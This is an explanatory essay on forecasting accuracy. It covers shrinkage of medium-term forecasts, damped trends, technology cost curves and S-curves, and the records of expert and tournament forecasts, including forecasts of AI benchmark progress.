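Forecasters can often improve a medium-term forecast by moving it part of the way towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. The right amount depends on how much similar past forecasts overstated differences from the average, and it usually grows with the horizon. For example, the IMF should have moved its five-year growth forecasts for low-income countries almost halfway to the average.

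The formula is:

new forecast = b × old forecast + (1 − b) × average

Suppose a forecaster expects a country to grow by 7% in five years' time, and average growth is 4%. With b = 0.8, the new forecast is 6.4%, and with b = 0.5 it is 5.5%. With b = 0, the forecaster ignores the original forecast and uses 4%.

### Estimating b from past forecasts

To estimate b, a forecaster collects past forecasts with their outcomes and finds the straight line that best predicts the outcomes:

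outcome = a + b × forecast

Suppose countries with forecasts of 7% grew by 5.5% on average, and countries with forecasts of 1% grew by 2.5%. The forecasts differ by six points and the outcomes by three, so b is 0.5.

The line also corrects for bias. If the forecasts averaged 5% and the outcomes 4%, a forecast of 7% is two points above the average forecast. With b = 0.5, the corrected forecast is one point above the average outcome, or 5%.

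A b of 1 means forecasters have not exaggerated, but their forecasts may still have little skill. A forecaster who always stays within a tenth of a point of the average could have a b of 1 and be hardly more accurate than forecasting the average itself. In general, b equals the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, times the standard deviation of the outcomes, divided by that of the forecasts. Persistence forecasts vary as much as the outcomes do, so their b is the correlation r, as in the blend of persistence and the average.

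A small sample gives a poor estimate of b. With 20 independent past forecasts that vary as much as the outcomes, an estimated b of 0.5 has a 95% range of about 0.1 to 0.9. Weather forecasters have far more cases, so probabilistic bias correction can estimate several weights at once.

### How much the IMF's forecasts exaggerated

Hellwig (2018), in *Overfitting in Judgment-based Economic Forecasts*, fitted this line to IMF growth forecasts issued since 1990. The necessary pull towards the average increased with the horizon, mostly because of emerging and developing economies. In low-income countries, forecasts five years ahead needed to move almost 50% of the way to the average. Yearly forecasts for advanced economies showed no systematic need for a pull, though forecasts of their total growth over five years benefited from some.

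Hellwig's explanation is overfitting, which means fitting a model to details of a limited set of past cases that don't hold in new ones. In a simulation, Hellwig created data in which 49 variables affected the outcome, then tested models that used between none and all of them. With a large sample, the model with all 49 variables made the best forecasts. With a small sample, it did worse than a model with none, because it had to estimate 49 weights from too few cases and the errors in those estimates outweighed the information in the variables. Its forecasts needed to be pulled about halfway towards the average.

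Economists have a small sample too. Forty years of data on 190 countries gives 7,600 country-years, but only 1,520 separate five-year periods. Even these periods are not independent, because countries tend to boom and slump together. For a global influence such as the oil price, they have just 40 yearly observations.

Hellwig also compared the variables that predicted the IMF's forecasts with those that predicted actual growth. The forecasters gave too much weight to the previous year's growth and to investment, and too little to the real exchange rate, which compares a country's prices with those abroad. This supports the overfitting account more directly than a low b does, because a low b shows that forecasters overreacted but not to what or why.

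The most extreme shrinkage replaces the forecast with the average. Hellwig used the average growth rate of all countries since 1970 as the forecast for every country. At five years, this had a slightly smaller squared error than the IMF's forecasts, although the difference was not statistically significant.

It is harder to show that shrinkage would have helped at the time. When Hellwig re-estimated b each year from earlier data only, the corrected forecasts were more accurate overall, mainly because those for low-income countries improved. Forecasts for advanced and emerging economies became slightly worse, which suggests that the best b had changed. A statistical model that used few variables and shrank their weights was more accurate than the IMF's forecasts at all but very short horizons. Its advantage was significant at five years but also came from low-income countries.

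These tests may be a little unfair to the IMF, which tells its economists to forecast the most likely outcome under a given set of policies. Deep recessions can pull average growth below its most likely value, so an economist could follow this instruction perfectly and still look too optimistic.

### Optimism that grows with the horizon

Ho and Mauro (2015), in *Prognosis*, found that the IMF's five-year growth forecasts for 188 countries from 1990 to 2007 were too high on average, and that the bias increased with the horizon. They also examined ten-year forecasts by the IMF and the World Bank for 70 developing countries. If a country's income per person had grown by 2.4% a year over the past decade, which was the sample average, the typical forecast for the next decade was 3.1%. Their model, based on how quickly past growth rates had returned to the mean, predicted 2.0%. The gap was larger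 for countries that had recently grown fast. The ten-year comparison is with a model instead of actual growth, so the five-year record is stronger evidence of bias.

Growth in one decade is a poor guide to growth in the next. Ho and Mauro found correlations between zero and 0.5, depending on the period and the countries' income. They estimate that a country has, on average, a 30% chance of keeping its past growth rate and a 70% chance of returning to the world average. Weighting the two outcomes by these probabilities gives the same forecast as shrinkage with b = 0.3. If the world average is 4%, a country that grew at 7% gets a forecast of 4.9%.

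Forecasters may find it hard to justify such a low figure. They have no obvious reason to predict a slowdown if a country's institutions and schools have not changed. They are also reluctant to assume that a country will have another civil war or that its government will break its promises. Ho and Mauro suggest asking why a fast-growing country should keep beating the average, instead of why it should slow down.

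The error can be costly. In their example, a government expects its debt to stay at 50% of GDP, but growth is one percentage point a year lower than forecast. If it doesn't adjust its budget, its debt passes 70% of GDP after ten years and 120% after twenty.

### Damping a trend

For a steadily growing quantity, forecasters can shrink the trend instead of the level. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, developed a widely used way to do this, now called the damped trend. It is a form of exponential smoothing, which estimates the current level and trend of a series by giving the most weight to recent data. The forecast for h periods ahead is:

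level + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × trend

The damping parameter φ (phi) normally lies between 0 and 1. If sales are 100 and rising by 10 a year, the forecasts are:

| Years ahead | No damping (φ = 1) | φ = 0.9 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 109 | 108 |
| 2 | 120 | 117 | 114 |
| 5 | 150 | 137 | 127 |
| 10 | 200 | 159 | 136 |
| Eventual limit | None | 190 | 140 |

This shrinks the yearly increase towards zero, with b equal to φʰ. At φ = 0.8, the forecast includes 80% of the trend in the first year, 33% in the fifth and 11% in the tenth.

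Software usually chooses the φ that would have given the smallest errors in forecasting past data one period ahead. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, interprets φ/(1 − φ) as the average number of periods a trend lasts before it changes. That is nine periods for φ = 0.9, but only one for φ = 0.5, when extrapolating the trend would be foolish. A φ chosen for its accuracy one year ahead may be wrong for a ten-year forecast, since that accuracy doesn't show how long the trend will last.

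### The damped trend's record

Gardner and McKenzie tested their damped method on the 1,001 business, economic and demographic series from the first of the M competitions, a series of large contests between forecasting methods. One period ahead, its average error was 8.3%, against 8.7% for the same method without damping. At 18 periods, the errors were 21.7% and 24.8%. The median errors were closer, and at six periods the undamped method had the slightly lower median (9.1% against 9.3%). Much of the benefit therefore came from avoiding a few very large misses.

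In the M3 competition, which used 3,003 series, the Theta method did better than the damped trend. But Gardner points out that Theta is equivalent to exponential smoothing with half the slope of a straight line through the data, so it shrank trends too. In *Why the damped trend works*, Gardner and McKenzie (2011) later fitted their damped trend method to the M3 series, and the fitted model included some damping in 84% of them. When they set the starting values differently, the figure was 70%.

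The M4 competition used 100,000 series and was the first in which a neural model beat the traditional methods, according to *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026). The winner combined a neural network with exponential smoothing. *The M4 Competition* reports that the winner was close to 10% more accurate than the benchmark, an average of three kinds of exponential smoothing: one without a trend, one with a full trend and one with a damped trend.

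*Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) compared these methods with newer models on 1,000 of the monthly M4 series. The benchmark's error was 9% lower than that of a seasonally adjusted persistence forecast. TimesFM-3, a neural network that Google trained on a large collection of other series and released in August 2026, had an error 14% lower than the persistence forecast's. The best of the original M4 entries did better than both, with an error 17% lower than the persistence forecast's.

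In forecasts of 101 economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, TimesFM-3 and the classical methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. A few series raised TimesFM-3's average error because it extended recent movements, such as the 2024 fall in short-term interest rates, much too far.

Other new models can damp trends too much. Cherif (2026), in *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win*, tested Chronos, another pretrained network, on artificial series with known trends. Its forecasts rose at 80% of the true rate when the trend was linear but only 36% when it was exponential. On 36 real series, this damping seemed to help when trends were weak. On the half with weaker trends, Chronos had an average scaled error of 0.98, compared with 1.67 for exponential smoothing with an undamped trend. On the other half, the errors were 1.39 for Chronos and 1.64 for exponential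 smoothing, and the difference was not significant.

### When averaging several forecasts helps

Averaging reduces error because forecasters' mistakes partly cancel. Suppose n forecasts each have a typical error of 2 points, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ (rho). The squared error of their average is:

4 × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

If the errors are independent, averaging five forecasts reduces the typical error from 2 points to 0.9. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the typical error falls only to 1.65, and adding more forecasts cannot bring it below 1.55. Averaging economists' forecasts therefore helps little when they study the same data and miss the same recession.

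The average can also be worse than the best of its members. If two forecasts have independent errors, their average beats the better one only when the worse one's squared error is less than three times as large. Ebrahim and colleagues found that on the monthly M4 series, the average of three classical methods had an error of 0.907, while its members scored between 0.923 and 0.970. But across 36 simulated settings, the average's error exceeded that of the best method in each setting by a mean of 27% and a median of 11%. For ARIMA, a member that models how each value depends on earlier ones, the mean was only 14% and the median 3%. Theta, another member, had failed badly in some settings and raised the average's error.

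Unequal weights can help if a forecaster knows which methods suit the series. In *Rule-Based Forecasting*, Collopy and Armstrong (1992) wrote 99 rules for weighting four methods according to features of the series, such as instability and the direction in which known causes were pushing it. On 90 yearly series, the rules gave a median error 13% lower than equal weights did for forecasts one year ahead, and 42% lower for six years ahead. The rules helped most when trends were clear, uncertainty was low and the forecaster knew the subject well. Without that knowledge, equal weights are a sensible default.

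An average of several forecasts may also need less shrinkage than the individual forecasts. Hellwig cites work by Bordalo and colleagues in which individual forecasters overreacted to their own information, while their average forecast responded too slowly to news, so pulling that average towards the past could make it worse.

### Should forecasters always be conservative?

In *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2014) proposed that all forecasts should be conservative, meaning consistent with cumulative knowledge about the past and present. Their 28 guidelines include damping uncertain trends and combining different methods. They reviewed 150 comparisons and found none in which following a guideline made forecasts less accurate. On average, following a guideline reduced error by 28%.

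The 28% figure gives every guideline equal weight, regardless of how much evidence supports it. Damping the trend of an unstable series reduced error by 5% in ten comparisons. Damping when the forecast horizon is longer than the historical record reduced error by 43%, but in only one comparison. Combining forecasts from different methods has better support, reducing error by an average of 18% in 16 comparisons.

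Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, accepted the advice for the average case but objected to applying it automatically. They tested several methods on 998 monthly M3 series and measured errors against a seasonally adjusted persistence forecast. Exponential smoothing without a trend, which they considered conservative, did 6% worse than persistence overall. On series where the ranking of methods had been stable, it did 37% worse, while ARIMA did 7% better. The damped trend was the most accurate method overall (6% better) and on the stable series (9% better). These results count against ignoring trends but support moderate damping.

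Their second counterexample was a forecast of American petrol prices from four variables. Armstrong and colleagues recommend moving the weights in such models towards equality. With nine years of data, equal weights increased the error by 14% at horizons of one to six months and by 11% at seven to twelve months. With two years of data, they made almost no difference at the shorter horizons and increased the error by 6% at the longer ones. This is consistent with Hellwig's account of overfitting, because simplifying a model adds more error when there is enough data to estimate its weights.

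Gardner supported conservatism but wanted the data to determine the amount of damping. He thought it too cautious to damp a trend towards zero just because the horizon is longer than the record. When he forecasts how many frequent-flyer miles airline customers will redeem, a merger or rule change can make most of the old data irrelevant. This leaves him with a short record, but he often has strong reasons to expect growth over a longer period than the record covers.

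### When the average no longer fits

Shrinkage works only if the average still describes the system. Suppose a forecast has a typical error of 2 points from noise, and the true expected value is D points from the average. Moving the forecast halfway to the average halves the noise but adds a consistent error of D/2. The squared error falls from 4 to 2 if D is 2, but rises from 4 to 10 if D is 6. The best weight on the original forecast, b, is D² ÷ (D² + 4), which is 0.5 when D is 2 and 0.9 when D is 6.

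Nobody knows D in advance, so forecasters rely on how far outcomes have usually been from the average. If a country's expected growth has permanently risen from 4% to 7%, shrinkage with b = 0.5 turns a correct forecast of 7% into 5.5%, and makes the same error every year. Re-estimating b corrects this only slowly, because the outcome of a five-year forecast isn't known for five years. People who underestimated recent AI progress would have done even worse if they had pulled their forecasts further towards past rates.

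Gardner cites a 1989 review by Steven Schnaars of forecasts for new technologies and markets from the previous thirty years. The review found that most were too high and that the largest errors came from expecting growth to accelerate. This is a reason to damp a technology trend only if the technology is likely to slow down as those in the review did.

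## How far into the future do technology trends hold?

The costs of many technologies have fallen at fairly steady rates for decades, and extending those rates has given useful cost forecasts ten or more years ahead. The same trends are much less reliable for predicting when something will happen, such as the year a technology becomes cheaper than its rival or stops spreading.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

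Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters now also apply "Moore's law" to any technology whose cost falls by about the same percentage each year. Under Wright's law, from 1936, cost instead falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles.

*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) reports that Wright's law and Moore's law have beaten several alternatives in tests on about 60 technologies, and that it is still unclear which is better. Past data can hardly separate them, because production has usually grown exponentially. Suppose cost falls by 20% with each doubling of production, and production doubles every two years. Both laws then predict a fall of 67% over ten years. If production starts doubling only every four years, Wright's law predicts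 a fall of 43%, while Moore's law still predicts 67%.

Baumgärtner and Farmer use Moore's law to forecast that solar electricity will be about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Wright's law gives $12 to $15 if solar spreads at a plausible, slower rate. Agreement between the two laws is only weak evidence that a forecast is right, because when one law is wrong, the other is usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*).

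### How the errors grow

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) calculates how quickly the errors in Moore's law forecasts should grow. It models the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it changes each year by a constant amount (the drift) plus a random shock. Each shock has a permanent effect, so if a shortage makes a product 10% more expensive this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 10%.

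To make a forecast, they take the latest cost and add the average past yearly change for each year ahead. Let K be the typical size of a shock, m the number of yearly changes in the record and t the horizon in years. The shocks still to come add K²t to the expected squared error. The estimated drift is also off by about K/√m a year. Over t years that grows to Kt/√m, which is K²t²/m when squared. Together:

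expected squared error = K² × (t + t²/m)

With ten years of data, the part in brackets is:

| Horizon | Future shocks (t) | Uncertain trend (t²/m) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 years | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 years | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 years | 20 | 40 | 60 |

Uncertainty about the trend adds little to forecast error at first. It adds as much as future shocks do when the horizon is as long as the historical record, and more beyond that. If shocks are about 10% (K = 0.1), a ten-year forecast is typically off by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction.

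Real errors are larger for two reasons. Forecasters have to estimate K from the same short record, which multiplies the squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 1.29 here. Shocks in neighbouring years also tend to push in the same direction, which roughly doubles the squared error at longer horizons. With both corrections, the typical ten-year error becomes a factor of about 2.

### Forecasting from past dates

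Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. Starting from each possible year, they used only the previous five yearly changes to forecast up to 20 years ahead, making more than 6,000 forecasts in all. The errors grew with the horizon much as the corrected formula predicts. They had chosen the strength of the link between neighbouring shocks to match the overall size of the errors, so that match is weaker evidence for the formula than the fact that one value fitted all 20 horizons.

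The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, which gives little reason to damp these trends within a decade. Further ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Longer records, up to the 16 yearly changes in the main comparison, made the forecasts more accurate. Old data would have been more of a hindrance if the trends had changed often.

The choice of technologies probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record. One of these was nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to leave out.

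They also published a real forecast of solar module costs. Modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the trend of about 10% a year implied $0.30 in 2023. Their formula gives a two-in-three chance of a cost between $0.15 and $0.62. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the 2023 cost at $0.26 in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 in 2013 dollars. The forecast was slightly too high but far better than assuming no change. The outcome was not a severe test of the range, however, because the top was four times the bottom.

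### Why skill can rise with the horizon

Costs like these have no stable average to return to, so the natural alternative to trend extrapolation is persistence, which forecasts no change. The same future shocks cause errors in both forecasts, but persistence also misses the whole trend. For solar modules in 2013, with a drift of 0.10, a K of 0.15 and 33 yearly changes, the simple formula gives extrapolation a skill of 0.29 against persistence at one year and 0.76 at ten.

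As the horizon lengthens, skill falls in weather forecasting but rises in technology forecasting, because a steady trend adds up faster than random shocks do. The technology forecast still becomes less accurate in absolute terms, and the calculation assumes that the trend lasts.

A weak trend may not be worth extrapolating. In Farmer and Lafond's data, aluminium became about 2% cheaper a year, with shocks of about 8%. With only five yearly changes to estimate the trend from, the error in the estimate would typically be larger than the trend, and predicting no change in price would be the better forecast at every horizon.

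### From a trend to a date

An error in a cost forecast can also be expressed as an error in time. At a decline of 10% a year, solar module prices take about seven years to halve, so a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two is off by about seven years.

Farmer and Lafond give the example of a rival technology that in 2013 costs a third as much as solar and, on average, gets no cheaper. If solar's cost follows its trend, it falls to the rival's after 11 years. But by their formula, if the rival's cost stays exactly constant, solar has a 10% chance of being cheaper after five years and a more than 20% chance of still being more expensive after 20.

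Often the forecaster doesn't know exactly what level the technology has to reach, either. Suppose a product will become practical once some component is ten times better than it is today, though the true requirement could be anywhere from five to twenty times. The table gives the number of years until it gets there:

| Yearly improvement | 5 times better | 10 times better | 20 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
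| 20% | 8.8 | 12.6 | 16.4 |
| 25% | 7.2 | 10.3 | 13.4 |
| 30% | 6.1 | 8.8 | 11.4 |

Even if we know a technology must improve tenfold, an error of five percentage points in its annual rate of improvement moves the date by about two years. If the threshold is also uncertain, the range runs from 6 to 16 years. Doubling the required improvement always adds one doubling time, so a vague threshold matters less when progress is fast. For something that doubles every year, misjudging the requirement by a factor of two moves the date by only a year.

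Progress can also come in jumps. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) used 1.74 million catalogue records to track the best electronic components on sale. It counted an advance whenever performance rose by more than about 26% between one observation and the next. Among the 29 capabilities it examined most closely, 78% of these surges lasted a single year. The definition partly explains this result, because a steady gain of 10% a year would never count as an advance.

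They then tried to forecast advances in 204 capabilities from 2005 to 2023, using only earlier data each time. A model with four measures of past progress did worse when they added 20 measures of the market, such as competition between manufacturers. When the larger model gave a 30 to 40% chance of an advance, one followed only 10% of the time. That is about how often advances happened overall, so the base rate would have been a better forecast in those cases.

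### S-curves look exponential until late

The spread of a technology has a limit, such as the number of people who might want a phone. Adoption typically starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, tracing an S-curve. In the most common version, the logistic curve, the growth rate is:

k × (1 − y/L)

Here y is the present level, L is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. A technology at 5% of its ceiling is still growing at 95% of its initial rate. Early data therefore give a fairly good estimate of k but little information about L, as *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains.

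Three technologies that all stand at 5 today, with k at 30% a year, would develop like this:

| Years from now | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 | 22 | 22 |
| 10 | 51 | 92 | 100 |
| 15 | 83 | 311 | 450 |
| 20 | 96 | 670 | 2,017 |

Noisy data could easily hide the differences for the first five years. By year 15, the highest figure is more than five times the lowest.

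Fitting an S-curve to early data often makes forecasters expect a slowdown too soon. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Production kept rising, and later forecasters repeatedly predicted that the peak was near.

Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, measured this bias by fitting curves to 10,000 simulated technologies with known ceilings. When a technology had reached 5% of its ceiling, the median estimate of that ceiling was 0.4 times the true value, and the bias lasted until the technology had reached 30 to 40%. A common alternative method had a median estimate of 0.7 times the true ceiling, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times.

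Data from older technologies can help forecast newer ones. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, found that 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones, followed S-curves of nearly the same shape. When they used this shape to forecast each technology from the point where it had reached 5% of its ceiling, the forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even decades ahead. Wagenvoort's thesis adds that these early forecasts were less accurate for the point where a technology had reached about 60% of its ceiling than for the ceiling itself. The researchers do not fully understand why the errors peak there, and the peak flattens out when they measure the horizon in years.

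All 120 technologies had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceilings. Someone looking at a new technology cannot know that it will mature in the same way, or that it is now at 5% of its ceiling. For solar power, which is still growing almost exponentially, Wagenvoort and colleagues forecast between 18 and 290 petawatt-hours a year in 2050 with 90% confidence, a 16-fold range.

### When extrapolation beat the experts on solar power

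The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, repeatedly published scenarios in which annual solar installations stayed close to their most recent level. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a graph by Auke Hoekstra in which the line for each new edition starts higher than the last and goes flat after its first year.

In effect, this was a persistence forecast of yearly installations. The world installed about 135 gigawatts (GW) of solar in 2020, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. It installed 605 GW in 2025, 12% more than in 2024, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026). Installations in 2024 were therefore about 540 GW, four times the 2020 level. Assuming any steady growth rate up to about 60% a year from 2020 would have given a closer forecast for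 2024 than assuming no growth.

The IEA's scenarios show what might follow from a given set of policies, so a miss is not always a forecasting error. But commercial analysts were also too cautious. PV Tech reports that in 2019 Wood Mackenzie expected solar installations to top out at 120 to 125 GW a year through 2024.

Extrapolation has also erred by overestimating growth. In the paper that forecast solar costs well, Farmer and Lafond extended the growth trend in solar output and found that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They warned that they had no good error estimates for output. By Wagenvoort's figures, solar produced about 6% of the world's electricity in 2024, and a much smaller share of its energy.

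Two forecasts of solar growth between 2025 and 2030 are now being tested. In October 2025 the IEA forecast that the world would add 3.6 terawatts (TW) of solar capacity over those six years, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). That is again a flat 600 GW a year. Wagenvoort, after correcting a fitted S-curve for its usual bias, projects about 7.2 TW over the same period. That would require installations to grow by about 27% a year from 2026. If they keep growing at 2025's rate of 12%, the total will be about 4.9 TW, which is closer to the IEA's figure.

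### Trends that broke

Processor speed is a well-known example of a trend that stopped. Intel's fastest desktop chip ran at 66 megahertz in early 1993 and 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, doubling in speed about every two years. At that pace it would have passed 2,000 gigahertz by early 2023. Intel's fastest chip then could briefly reach 6 gigahertz, because chips running much faster would have overheated. The number of transistors on a chip kept rising, so a forecaster's success depended heavily on which measure of progress they had extrapolated.

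Some slowdowns are easier to predict. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of wind power into parts and found that turbines had become about 4% cheaper a year since 1980, while the other costs of building a wind farm had not fallen in almost three decades. As turbines get cheaper, those other costs make up more of the total. They therefore expect the cost of wind electricity to fall more and more slowly towards a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, even if each part stays on its present trend.

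Other breaks are harder to anticipate. Farmer and Lafond note that the cost of building coal plants fell for decades, until the trend reversed around 1980. Several of the technologies in their test also had breaks, so the error ranges already allow for breaks at the rate found in the test. This helps someone forecasting many technologies at once, but the ranges do not show whether a particular technology's trend is about to end.

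### How did older technology forecasts turn out?

Most technology forecasts name an invention and say roughly when it will arrive, rather than extending a measured trend. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of experts judge the list, and Open Philanthropy later considered the method sound enough not to repeat the exercise. The panel rated fewer than half of the forecasts as good and timely, but about 80% of those about computers and communications.

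That difference suggests that some fields are easier to forecast, but all 100 forecasts came from one book, with an average of only about 11 per field. The forecasts also have no base rate to be compared with. In a fast-moving field, a forecaster might score 80% just by assuming that most plausible ideas will work eventually.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared forecasts by method, horizon and seven other features. Only method and horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy, with quantitative forecasts beating qualitative ones and shorter horizons beating longer ones. But forecasters can use quantitative methods only where someone has measured progress for years, and technologies with such records may be easier to forecast by any method. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much a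 fitted curve would help with a technology that has only a few years of data.

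## How well have people forecast two to ten years ahead, in world affairs and in AI?

Experts have forecast some slow political changes ten years ahead much better than a base rate would, though the evidence comes from a handful of events. In AI, most forecasts that have come due underestimated how fast test scores would rise, while some famous forecasts about jobs expected change too soon. Very few AI forecasts made five to ten years ahead have come due.

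### Tetlock's early study of experts

In the late twentieth century, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists to forecast political and economic events one, three or five years ahead, both inside and outside their own fields. He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) reject the common reading of the book as proof that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Experts did, however, struggle to beat well-informed people from other fields, and they had trouble beating base rates for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened, at a rate that varied with the region, the period and the subject. The main study provided no evidence about forecasts beyond five years.

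### Borders and nuclear weapons

Tetlock had also asked a few longer-range questions of two small groups, 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also considered 40 possible secessions and border changes. The last of the 25-year forecast periods ended in 2022.

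Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects on which forecasters had a reasonable chance of doing well. They left out countries like Iceland, which would have made the test too easy. They scored each forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

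| Subject and horizon | Share that changed | Base rate | "No change" | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
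| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Expertise helped in forecasting nuclear weapons, where the nuclear experts had a skill against the base rate of about two thirds at ten years and about a half at 25. It made no difference in forecasting borders, where experts and non-experts both had a skill of about a third at ten years and roughly an eighth at 25.

When the nuclear experts gave a country a better than even chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the non-experts, so they were not just predicting proliferation everywhere.

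These scores are impressive for people who spent about a minute on each country. The base rate in the table had an unfair advantage, because Tetlock and colleagues calculated it from what happened after the forecasts. But it assigned Sweden the same probability as Pakistan, so anyone who knew which countries had active weapons programmes could have beaten it. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that answers to about four simple questions would reproduce most of what the experts knew.

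All the nuclear changes came from India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Pakistan tested right after India did, so the three cases were not independent. The statistical tests compared 126 scores, but most of these came from the same countries at different horizons. Only one of the 42 five-year questions ended in a change, which is why a forecast of "no change" did so well on them.

The study also examined how people extend a forecast to a longer horizon. If an event has a constant 10% chance in each five-year period, the chance that it happens at least once in n periods is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more gave lower long-range figures than this calculation would, as if they had adjusted too little from their first answer. The nuclear experts came closest to this calculation.

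We can also learn only so much from scores for rare events, because history happens only once. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. No one did, so the experts scored better. They would have scored worse if someone had, and nobody knows how close the world came to that.

### Why long-range forecasts can look more accurate than short ones

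*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up to the study, measures how well forecasters ranked cases by the chance that they gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. For nuclear weapons 25 years ahead, this was 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists. For borders, the best figure was 0.86, at five years. Pooling the 25-year nuclear forecasts with the five-year border forecasts would make accuracy appear to improve with the horizon.

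The same problem affects forecasting platforms, websites where people put probabilities on questions with a set deadline. Suppose a platform's one-month questions are about close votes, and its five-year questions are about rare disasters, of which 3% happen. Someone who gives one side of each vote a 70% chance, and is right 70% of the time, has a Brier score of 0.21. Someone who gives every disaster a 3% chance has a score of 0.03. The five-year forecasts look seven times as accurate, but they have no skill against the base rate. The one-month forecasts have a skill of 0.16 against a coin toss.

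Average scores for whatever questions were open at each horizon can't separate the effect of time from the difficulty of the questions. Weather centres avoid this problem by forecasting the same date repeatedly as it approaches. A forecasting platform can do something similar by scoring forecasts of the same questions at different times before the deadline.

Questions of the form "Will this happen by 2035?" are also hard to score early, because the only answer they can get before 2035 is yes. Suppose 100 such events each have a 5% chance of happening every year. About 40 will have happened after ten years, so 40% is the right forecast. After three years, about 14 of the questions will have been answered, all with yes. Anyone who scored the forecasts on those 14 alone would conclude that 40% was far too low.

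Old published forecasts are also hard to use. Open Philanthropy commissioned a follow-up study on long-range forecasting, but its results were hard to learn from.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The best records of AI forecasting come from exercises that fixed the questions in advance. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants, including subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments). Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 have come due, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results.

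Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability they gave to what happened on three tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
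| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so someone who misjudged that would have missed on every question. The results are therefore closer to one large miss than to four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

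The same people expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million.

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, so their better results on AI may partly reflect a general tendency to expect fast progress. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

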